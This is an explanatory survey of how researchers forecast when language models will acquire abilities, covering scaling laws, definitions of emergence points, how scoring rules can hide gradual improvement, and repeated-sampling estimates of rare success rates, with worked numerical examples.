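# Predicting when language models will acquire an ability, from smaller or less-trained models

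## What an emergence point is and what predicting one requires

Emergence prediction means using language models that cannot yet do a task to estimate how much larger or better trained a model must be before it can. The problem exists because, on many tasks, small and somewhat larger models do no better than guessing, and then scores climb over a fairly narrow range of sizes. Three-digit addition in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model series, is a standard example. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got the sum right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80% of the time.

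Several groups would like to know in advance where such a climb starts. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) lists developers, who choose training data and architectures to produce abilities that may only appear in large models; policymakers, who need time to prepare for dangerous abilities such as deception or writing malicious software; and investors. Developers can usually afford to train a model at the largest size only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) notes, so they have to base their plans on smaller runs.

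### How developers train and test a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. Pretraining loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 nats, and at one in seven the loss would be 1.95 nats.

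Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate about six operations per parameter for each training token, so C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. Developers also save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, which researchers can test like finished models.

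The score to predict usually comes from few-shot prompting. Researchers put a few solved examples into the prompt, add a new question and let the model continue the text, without changing its parameters. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, through a short extra round of training on examples of the task. The floor for the few-shot score is the chance level, which is the score a model would get by guessing. This is 25% on four-option questions and about zero when the model has to write out the answer.

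### Why a predictable loss does not give a predictable score

When a developer trains larger and larger models by one recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, write this scaling law as

L = cN^(−a) + L₀

where c and a are positive constants that researchers fit to the small models, and L₀ is the irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove because text itself is partly random. Each doubling of N takes away the same fraction of whatever still lies above L₀. The original version by Kaplan and colleagues had no L₀ and an exponent of about 0.076, so that doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. Hoffmann and colleagues added a term for data that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. Even the loss is only predictable up to a point: according to *Predicting Large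 Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Hoffmann formula does worse as the compute gap widens between the fitted runs and the run it has to predict.

A developer can forecast the next model's average training loss, L, reasonably well, but that forecast doesn't directly give its task scores. The probability that a model gives answer y to question x is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that particular answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that ℓ and L are different quantities. L is an average over every token of every training document, and some documents have much lower losses than others. If nothing like the question occurs in the training text, ℓ also depends on how well the model generalises. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict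 than a seasonal average.

The addition example gives a feeling for the sizes involved. On the Kaplan formula, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters lowers the loss by roughly 18%. Over the same stretch addition went from 8% to 80%, and one could know the first figure exactly without having any idea of the second. (Part of such jumps may come from scoring rules that give no credit for nearly right answers, which is a dispute of its own.)

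### The definition, and an example from BIG-bench

Most researchers use the definition from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022). *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. On a plot of score against scale, the score stays near chance and then rises well above it. The emergence point is the scale at which the rise begins. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. This leaves open whether some other measurement of the smaller models would predict them better.

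One example is a task from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, that covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, followed the same pattern, with its score rising at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

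So the same task has two emergence points a factor of five apart in compute, depending on who trained the model. An emergence point therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the task. The difference is starker on 14 BIG-bench tasks, where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion are near chance, while PaLM, a later Google model, is above chance with 62 billion parameters and less compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons.

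The emergence point also depends on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten runs with different seeds at each of several sizes of Pythia, a public model family. At the smaller sizes, some runs learn a simple repetition task and others never do. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten learn it, but at different moments in training. A single figure for a recipe's emergence point therefore leaves out some variation between runs, and developers can afford too few runs at large scale to estimate it well.

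### Three units and three ways to find the point

Researchers state emergence points in parameters, compute or pretraining loss. Parameters are the easiest to look up but probably the least informative. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but training it took similar compute because it used far more text. Loss reflects both model size and the amount of training text. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text and found that models with equal loss scored about equally regardless of size. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, their models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2.

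The scaling law turns such a threshold into a size. Setting L equal to the threshold η and solving for N gives

N = (c / (η − L₀))^(1/a)

The drawback is that loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. A loss threshold of 2.2 for one developer's models can't be applied to another's unless both measure loss on the same text.

A definition must also specify where on the curve the emergence point lies. Snell and colleagues fit a bent line, flat at first and then sloping, and take its elbow. One could also fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and take its steepest point. Judging by eye is less bad than it sounds, but it leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 as emerging at 13 billion parameters, the size at which it got 8% of additions right. Someone who required enough accuracy for practical use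 would have chosen 175 billion.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose seven models from one family have losses of 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, and score 25, 25, 26, 28, 35, 50 and 65% on a four-option test. Their loss follows L = 0.8N^(−1/3) + 1.5, with N in billions of parameters, and the developer used 20 training tokens per parameter, which makes compute 120 times the square of the parameter count. The best-fitting bent line, with its flat part held at 25%, bends at a loss of 2.07, which corresponds to (0.8 / 0.57)³, or about 2.8 billion parameters.

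| Way of locating the point | Loss | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow of the bent line | 2.07 | 2.8 billion | 9.5 × 10²⁰ |
| By eye: first score plainly above 25% | 2.00 | 4.1 billion | 2.0 × 10²¹ |
| Steepest point of a sigmoid running from 25% to 75% | 1.90 | 8.0 billion | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

The three answers are within 0.17 nats of each other in loss, but the last corresponds to eight times as much compute as the first. The loss curve is nearly flat at these sizes, so lowering the loss slightly takes a great deal of training.

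### Extending a rise and predicting one

Two different prediction problems are often given the same name. In the first, some existing models already score above chance, and the task is to extend a curve that has begun to rise. In the second, all available models are pre-emergence, meaning they still score at or near chance, and the task is to predict where the rise will start. Snell and colleagues consider the first problem largely manageable, with highly accurate predictions already made, but they knew of no working method for the second before their own.

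The invented example shows why. Without the four best models, the remaining scores are 25, 25 and 26%. A bent line has a floor, an elbow and a slope, and these scores determine only the floor. An elbow at any loss below 2.2, followed by any slope, fits them about equally well. The 26% is weak evidence of improvement because, on a test of 1,000 four-option questions, guessing alone moves the score by about 1.4 points either way. Free-form answers remove lucky guesses, but a model that never succeeds and one that succeeds once in ten thousand tries would both be expected to get zero correct out of a few hundred.

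We also can't tell from a flat curve whether an ability will appear later or never. GPT-3, given one solved example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers wrongly suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. As Wei and colleagues recount, PaLM later rose above chance on the test at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the architectural change GPT-3's developers had proposed.

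A method for the second problem needs a signal that already differs among models scoring at chance and is related to their later scores. Hu and colleagues look for this signal in very rare correct answers, while Snell and colleagues look for it in what the models can do after fine-tuning.

### Backtests, advance predictions and lead

Most tests of these methods are backtests, in which researchers fit a formula without using the results of larger models that already exist, then check its prediction against those results. Snell and colleagues fitted theirs on checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model in OpenLLaMA, a public model family, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Backtests take little compute, and anyone can repeat them. Their weakness is that the researcher can know the answer while choosing the formula, the tasks and the standard of success.

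An advance prediction is one made before the target model's result is known. Hu and colleagues report predicting a 2.4-billion-parameter model's code-writing score before they began training it, but they did not predict an emergence point. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, time-stamped forecasts of when an ability would appear in individual training runs. The forecast intervals contained the actual time in 10 of 10 runs on one new configuration and 9 of 10 on another. This procedure is stricter than most, but the models were small and the abilities had known precursors inside the network. An advance prediction may also remain untested. Snell and colleagues estimated that a model trained with Meta's Llama 2 recipe would need about 325 billion parameters to show emergence on a hard programming benchmark, but they had no model of that size to test.

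To compare results, we also need to know how far ahead each prediction reached. The lead is the compute of the target model, or of the emergence point, divided by the compute of the largest model used in the fit. On MMLU, Snell and colleagues needed models trained with about 10²² FLOP, and the first checkpoint past the emergence point had used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the lead was between four and five. They compared this with the factor of 1,000 that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve.

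Leads this short are sensitive to how researchers define emergence and what they count as a correct prediction. In the invented family, a forecast from the three smallest models that correctly found the elbow would have a lead of 3.6. If the researchers instead defined emergence as the steepest point of the sigmoid and predicted that point correctly, the lead would be 29. Snell and colleagues count a prediction as correct if it falls within 0.1 nats of the true point, and in the invented family a model 0.1 nats past the elbow takes about three times as much compute to train as one at the elbow.

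## How scoring rules hide gradual improvement

The easiest way to find early signs of an ability in models that still fail at it is to score the same test questions more finely. Most benchmarks record only whether an answer is right, but the probability a model gives the correct answer shows how close it came. Wei and colleagues compared the two measures on tasks where models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP scored near chance. The models' loss on the correct answers was already falling while their scores stayed flat.

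Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many reported jumps come from the researcher's choice of scoring rule, while the models improve steadily.

### Exact match on a ten-token answer

Exact match gives one point if every token of the answer is right and nothing otherwise. Suppose a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its parameter count N, as the scaling laws describe. Schaeffer and colleagues use a simple power law with positive constants c and a, which gives the probability p of getting a single token right:

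loss = (c/N)^a

p = exp(−loss)

If the model gets each token right or wrong independently of the others, then for an answer of n tokens

exact-match rate ≈ pⁿ

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ n(1 − p)

The table works this out for a ten-token answer.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
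| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

If the errors in a ten-token answer are independent, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three expected errors and adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match rate. A further rise to 0.95 removes only 1.5 expected errors but adds 49 points. The exact-match rate can therefore jump even though the model improves gradually. Early progress barely shows because an answer with two mistakes scores zero, just like one with five. A small test can hide this progress altogether, since a model with an exact-match rate of 0.1% will usually get none of 200 questions right.

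### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered to the public, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer), performance improved gradually with model size.

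They also generated more test questions, and on this larger test all the models scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pⁿ predicts. The gap in model sizes probably adds to the impression of a jump, since there was no model to test between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 is off by 7,000 but may have only one token wrong. This matters less for prediction than for measuring skill, because a poor measure of arithmetic may still improve early. They also object that the exact-match results look smooth partly because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% seem mild. That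 is a fair complaint about the word "mirage", because the exact-match score does rise steeply, even though it was above zero beforehand.

For most other model families, the outputs were not public, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at which scoring rules had produced the published jumps. At most five of the 39 rules in BIG-bench showed any jumps. In a hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% of the cases came from exact match or from multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the model puts the most probability on the right option. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench tasks use those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that many tasks are also scored by other rules, which show no jump.

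The count of five also depends on a threshold. The researchers divided the total change in score by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes and, according to Berti and colleagues, required a ratio above 100. Scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90% would give a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call the rise from 20 to 90% a jump.

LaMDA's outputs were public, which allowed a more direct test. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up, over the options, the squared difference between the model's probability and the ideal one, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest.

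Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately by changing the scoring rule. Small networks that compress and reconstruct images made steadily smaller errors as their size increased. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. They say that only some of the claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that language models may still have emergent abilities.

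### From the probability of an option to multiple-choice accuracy

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests needs a different explanation, since the model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right. It only has to prefer one listed option to the others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from a model's loss to its accuracy, looking for the step at which the relation to compute weakens. For each question the calculation goes as follows:

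1. Take the log-probability of the right option, log p(right), measured against everything the model could have written next.
2. Exponentiate it to get p(right).
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, which gives the right option's share: p(right) / Σ p(option).
4. Score 1 if the right option has the largest share and 0 if it doesn't.

The researchers tested models with up to 13 billion parameters from five public families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the science exam ARC. For each question, they computed the correlation between training compute and score across the models and checkpoints in a family. A correlation near 1 means the score rises reliably with compute.

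On ARC Challenge, the harder part of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability. Converting it to a probability made no difference, because the rank correlation used here depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options cut the figure to about 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, while converting it to accuracy weakened the correlations further.

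The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations, the same ordering held at least 82% of the time under one standard correlation measure, and at least 86% and 90% of the time under two others.

So most of the damage on ARC Challenge happens at step 3, where the wrong options enter. For example, suppose only two of the options in an invented question get noticeable probability. A larger model raises the probability of the right one from 0.001 to 0.01 and that of the wrong one from 0.002 to 0.02. The last two rows show alternative outcomes for an even larger model.

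| Model | p(right) | p(wrong) | Loss on right option | Share of right option | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.001 | 0.002 | 6.9 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Large, outcome A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Large, outcome B | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 1 |

From the small to the medium model, the loss on the correct option improves by 2.3 nats while accuracy stays at zero. The Brier score doesn't change either, although it is continuous. Someone who extrapolated the loss perfectly would predict a loss of 2.3 nats for the large model but still not know whether that model answers correctly.

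Real models behave somewhat like this. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. This is plausibly because better models first learn what sort of answer the question calls for, which raises the probability of every sensible option. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. The right option is certain to win only if it has more than half of the options' total probability. With a share of 0.4 on a four-option question, it wins if the other three split the remainder evenly and loses if one of them gets all of it.

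Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because moving probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question, but they did not show that this works. They also calculated their correlations over whole model families, without holding out larger models for a backtest. The study therefore leaves open how much their suggestion would improve a forecast.

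It also tempers the 2023 result on LaMDA. The Brier score had made those jumps disappear, yet in the later study it did little to restore the link with compute. A curve can look smooth once all the points are in and still be hard to extend from the first few. (A modified version, the target-conditioned Brier score, appears in a method that splits benchmarks by question difficulty.)

### Rises that remain under a continuous score

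Snell and colleagues give two practical reasons why changing the metric may not help. First, the score people care about may really be all-or-nothing. A program that almost compiles is useless, and for a dangerous ability the policy question is usually whether the model succeeds. Second, a smooth substitute may be hard to find. For a long mathematical solution, the probability a model assigns to one reference text is a doubtful measure of its ability, since it could solve the problem in different words.

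They also checked whether a continuous metric removes the jump by replacing accuracy with a score based on log-probability. Emergence still appeared on MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, with six. Du and colleagues got the same result on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, using the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. Both measures began to improve only after pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold.

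The answer format may explain part of this. MMLU normally asks for a letter from A to D. Once a model has learned to reply with one of those letters, it puts nearly all the probability on them, and if it can't tell which is right, it gives each about 25%. The correct letter's log-probability is then about −1.39 and the Brier score is 0.75, and both can stay there while the model improves at other tasks. This is compatible with the high rank correlations in the 2024 study, because rank correlation depends only on whether a score keeps rising, not on how much it rises.

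*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise attributes the emergent trend on MMLU more to the answer format than to knowledge. Its experiments continued training small Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 partly re-randomised copies for each mixture. Berti and colleagues report that the copies split into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster, even when measured with a continuous loss. The chance of being in the successful cluster rose gradually with scale, so one run per model size could show either a jump or a smooth climb by chance.

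The sharpest changes appear within single training runs. In the Pythia experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the probability of the correct next token stayed very small and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers copied attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, which is good evidence that the jump came from a change inside the model rather than from the scoring rule. However, each of these tests used a single prompt, while a benchmark averages over thousands of questions that a model may learn at different times.

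The evidence supports a weaker claim than the 2023 paper's title suggests. The choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes. Forecasters can't assume that a continuous metric will change before the threshold, so they have to test it on the task in question.

### Converting a forecast back to the target score

When a continuous metric does improve early, forecasters can use it to estimate a trend from models that all appear to fail under exact match. In the ten-token example, per-token accuracies of 0.5 and 0.6 are easy to tell apart, but the corresponding exact-match rates, 0.1% and 0.6%, would be hard to distinguish on a few hundred questions.

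That slope predicts per-token accuracy, which forecasters still have to convert into the score they care about, and the conversion magnifies small errors. If the next model's per-token accuracy is forecast to be 0.90, give or take 0.02, its exact-match rate on a ten-token answer could be anywhere from 28% to 43%. On a 100-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the exact-match rate from 13% to 37%.

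The formula pⁿ also assumes that mistakes are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. A model that gets 90% of tokens right on ten-token answers could have an exact-match rate of zero, if every answer contains one mistake, or of 90%, if nine answers in ten are entirely right and every token of the tenth is wrong. Multiple-choice accuracy similarly depends on how probability is spread among the wrong options.

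Repeated sampling measures very low success rates under the original scoring rule, so it doesn't need to convert a continuous metric into a task score. Fits that use pretraining loss estimate this conversion from models whose scores have already begun to rise. A forecaster with only a continuous metric and models from before emergence has to assume the shape of the conversion, and can't properly test that assumption until a model starts to succeed.

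## Counting rare successes by repeated sampling

One pass through a test usually misses very rare successes. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI, has a lowest possible score above zero of one solved problem, or 0.6%. If a small model solves each problem once in 100,000 tries, one pass has about a 0.16% chance of finding any success. An evaluator would have to repeat the whole test about 600 times to expect one.

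Hu and colleagues get around this with a procedure they call PassUntil, which keeps sampling each question until the model succeeds:

1. The model writes an answer, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A program checks the answer.
3. The model tries again until r answers are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. The evaluator records the total number of samples, K.
4. The estimated pass rate for the question is r/K.
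5. If the successes don't come, sampling stops at 100,000 tries (10,000 on HumanEval).

Sampling stops after a few tries on easy questions, so most of the computing goes to the hard ones. In a pilot on two BIG-bench tasks, Hu and colleagues found that four small public models could answer most of the questions correctly given enough tries.

Hu and colleagues also explain that one can't calculate the pass rate from the probability of the reference answer alone, because there are other correct solutions and because a model can produce even a single string such as "123" from several token sequences.

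### How far to trust the estimate

The ratio r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, which means the pass rate that makes the observed K most probable. On average, though, it is too high. For r = 1 and a true rate p, its mean is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

If sampling stops at the first success, the mean estimate for a true rate of 0.01 is about 0.047. Lucky early successes raise the mean, since one time in a hundred the first answer is correct and the estimate is 100%. The bias grows as the rate falls, and at a true rate of 0.00001 the mean estimate is 11.5 times the true rate. Stopping at the second success lowers the mean estimate for a true rate of 0.01 to 0.019, which is still nearly double. A standard correction is to estimate the rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1), where K is the number of samples needed to reach r successes. This estimate is unbiased when r is 2 or more.

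It is unclear how much this bias affected the published results. The rates Hu and colleagues report for two HumanEval questions are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests that they drew a fixed number of samples rather than stopping at the first success. A fixed number would give an unbiased estimate, but the estimate would be zero for the hardest questions.

Estimates of rare success rates are also noisy unless they use many samples. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on the chance that a model reproduces its training text, gives the number of samples needed to measure a small rate p with a relative error of η as roughly 1/(η²p). Measuring a rate of 0.00001 to within 10% therefore takes about ten million samples for one question. Stopping at the first success takes 100,000 samples on average, but the resulting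 estimate can easily be several times too high or too low.

For fits that use the logarithm of the pass rate, *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) offers a better estimator from the same data. If the first success comes on sample K, the estimate of log p is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

and its average is exactly log p. A first success on the fourth try gives −1.83, which corresponds to a pass rate of 0.16, where 1/K would give 0.25. A question with no success at all still carries some information: 100,000 failures in a row put the pass rate below about 0.00003 with 95% confidence.

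### From pass rates to a larger model

To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues derive a formula for the pass rate, PU, from the scaling law for loss. As with exact match, the probability of a correct answer is the product of its token probabilities. If the loss on token i follows the usual law, that token has probability exp(−cᵢN^(−aᵢ) − L₀ᵢ), where N is the parameter count. Three assumptions then simplify the product:

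- One correct sequence is so much more probable than the others that the rest can be ignored.
- A good enough model would always get the answer right, so the irreducible loss L₀ᵢ is zero for every token.
- The loss on all the answer's tokens falls at the same speed, so there is a single exponent a.

Adding up the exponents and writing c for the sum of the cᵢ gives the task law:

PU = exp(−cN^(−a))

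Taking logarithms of the formula twice gives a straight line, log(−log PU) = log c − a log N, which two measured pass rates are enough to determine. For example, if a model with 0.1 billion parameters has a pass rate of 0.00001 and one with 1 billion has a pass rate of 0.01, then −log PU falls from 11.5 to 4.6. The tenfold increase in size has multiplied it by 0.4, and each further tenfold increase does the same.

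| Parameters | −log PU | Pass rate | Expected score on 164 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 11.5 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 1 billion | 4.6 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 1.84 | 0.16 | 26 |
| 100 billion | 0.74 | 0.48 | 78 |

In an ordinary evaluation, this family would seem to learn the task somewhere after 1 billion parameters, even though the underlying law is smooth. Solving the law for N gives an emergence point, which is about 2.9 billion parameters if "above chance" means a pass rate of 5% and 5.7 billion if it means 10%.

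Because r/K is biased, if every question had the rates in the table, an evaluator who stopped at the first success would on average measure 0.00012 and 0.047 for the two small models and forecast a rate of 0.35 for the 10-billion model, whose true rate is 0.16. Measuring the 10-billion model in the same way would also give about 0.35, so the forecast would appear correct.

The first assumption is plainly false for programming, and the third is made for convenience, so the law should probably be judged by how well its curve fits the data.

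### The forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter model

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter. The first series learned from computer code only and the second from a mixture of code and general text. In each series, they fitted the law to the six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the seventh model's results. Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-bench tasks, Emoji Movie (naming the film that a row of emojis describes) and Date Understanding (working out a date from a short description).

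They made each forecast in two ways. The dataset-level fit averages the pass rate over all questions for each model and puts a line through the averages. The instance-level fit gives every question its own c and a, then averages the forecasts. The second way exists because questions improve at very different speeds. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 80% at 1.5 billion parameters. On another it was zero for the three smallest models and had only reached 0.8% at 1.5 billion. The average of the two follows the easy problem almost exactly, then stalls as that problem approaches 100%, just when the hard one is starting to move. (OpenAI handled this in its GPT-4 coding forecast by grouping questions by difficulty.)

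Fitting each question separately also leaves little data for the hard problem, which has only three non-zero pass rates. For such questions, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference answer instead. They worked out how loss relates to pass rate on the easier questions, extrapolated each question's loss to 2.4 billion parameters, and converted it into a pass rate. The slope of that relation was 0.22 and 0.23 for HumanEval in the two series, but 0.43 for Emoji Movie and 0.96 for Date Understanding, so each task needs its own conversion.

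| Task and series | Measured pass rate | Dataset-level forecast | Error | Instance-level forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 0.05990 | 0.06550 | +9.3% | 0.05987 | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed text | 0.04279 | 0.05191 | +21.3% | 0.04402 | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed text | 0.00346 | 0.00377 | +9.0% | 0.00352 | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed text | 0.002608 | 0.002381 | −8.7% | 0.003112 | +19.3% |

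The 0.05% error reported in the paper's abstract is the best of the four. It must be partly luck, because even with 1,600 samples for each of the 164 problems, chance alone would shift the measured score by something like half a percent. Fitting each question separately reduced the error on three rows but increased it on the fourth, to 19% compared with 9% for the simpler fit.

These forecasts are good, but they cover a short distance. The target had 1.6 times the parameters of the largest fitted model and took about 2.5 times the compute, so the lead was 2.5. On the two BIG-bench tasks, the target model had still not acquired the ability by ordinary standards. Emoji Movie had 41 questions and a pass rate of 0.26%, so a normal run would produce about 0.1 correct answers on average. The forecasts show that very low pass rates change in an orderly way from one model to the next, but not that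 the same line continues through the steep part of the curve, which someone predicting an emergence point needs to know.

### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues classify tasks by plotting log(−log PU) against log N. A straight line means the task law holds, but on some tasks the line bends. A curve that flattens as N grows (convex) means improvement is slower than the law predicts, while one that steepens (concave) means improvement is speeding up, which they call accelerated emergence.

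The tasks that showed it come from a BIG-bench group called Unnatural In-context Learning. Each prompt gives the model four examples of an odd transformation, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!, and a new case to apply it to. Five of the eight tasks gave concave curves. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, which left too few points to judge the curve's shape.

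If improvement accelerates with scale, a forecast from small models will be too low. In the invented example, the exponent a was 0.4, giving a forecast of 16% at 10 billion parameters. If a doubled to 0.8 beyond 1 billion, the pass rate at 10 billion would be 48%, and the change could not have been predicted from the two smaller models' results.

A popular explanation for sudden abilities is that hard tasks take several steps, all of which have to succeed. Hu and colleagues prove that this gives the opposite curvature. If step i succeeds with probability exp(−cᵢN^(−aᵢ)), the whole chain succeeds with the product of these, so

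−log PU = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

The terms with large exponents shrink quickly, leaving mainly the step that improves most slowly, so progress on the chain slows down relative to the law. A ten-token answer still seems to appear suddenly under exact-match scoring, but that jump is visible on an ordinary plot of score against size, whereas the theorem concerns the double-logarithmic plot, where the task law is a straight line. Having several steps can therefore explain a jump in the score, but not progress faster than the law predicts.

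Their alternative is that a model contains several circuits, separate pieces of internal machinery that can each solve the task. If the model's pass rate is that of its best circuit, then log(−log PU) is the minimum of several straight lines and is therefore concave. Small models rely on a circuit that works slightly but improves slowly with size. At some size, another circuit that started worse but improves faster overtakes it.

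The evidence for this hypothesis is weak. Hu and colleagues found that a smooth blend of two lines matched the pass rates better than one line. But a better match was almost certain, because two lines have four adjustable numbers where one line has two, there were at most seven models to fit, and each task had only 20 questions. They didn't look inside the models for the circuits, and they describe their own validation as superficial. They fitted these curves after the fact and made no forecast from them. If the hypothesis is right, the method could fail, because a circuit too weak to affect small models' pass rates could still dominate in a large one.

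### Where sampling fails

PassUntil needs an automatic checker because 100,000 attempts at an essay are too many for people to read. The checker must also almost never accept a failed attempt. Wrongly accepting one attempt in 10,000 makes little difference when the true pass rate is 50%, but at a true rate of 0.00001 it produces about ten wrong acceptances for every real success.

In Emoji Movie, the checker accepted any output that contained the film's title, and some titles are common words such as "It". Large and small models had similar pass rates on those questions because both produced the words by accident. Hu and colleagues removed nine of the 50 questions for this reason, and three of 50 from Date Understanding because the answer appeared in the question. An evaluator who kept these questions would have measured mostly accidents. Hu and colleagues chose which to remove by looking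 at the questions, so the choice didn't depend on the target model's results.

The method fails on multiple-choice tests for the same reason, but on a larger scale, because guessing alone usually produces a correct answer within a few samples. The count therefore doesn't measure ability. Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that can't be solved by guessing, which excludes MMLU in its usual form and many of the best-known examples of emergence.

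### Cheaper estimates and longer backtests

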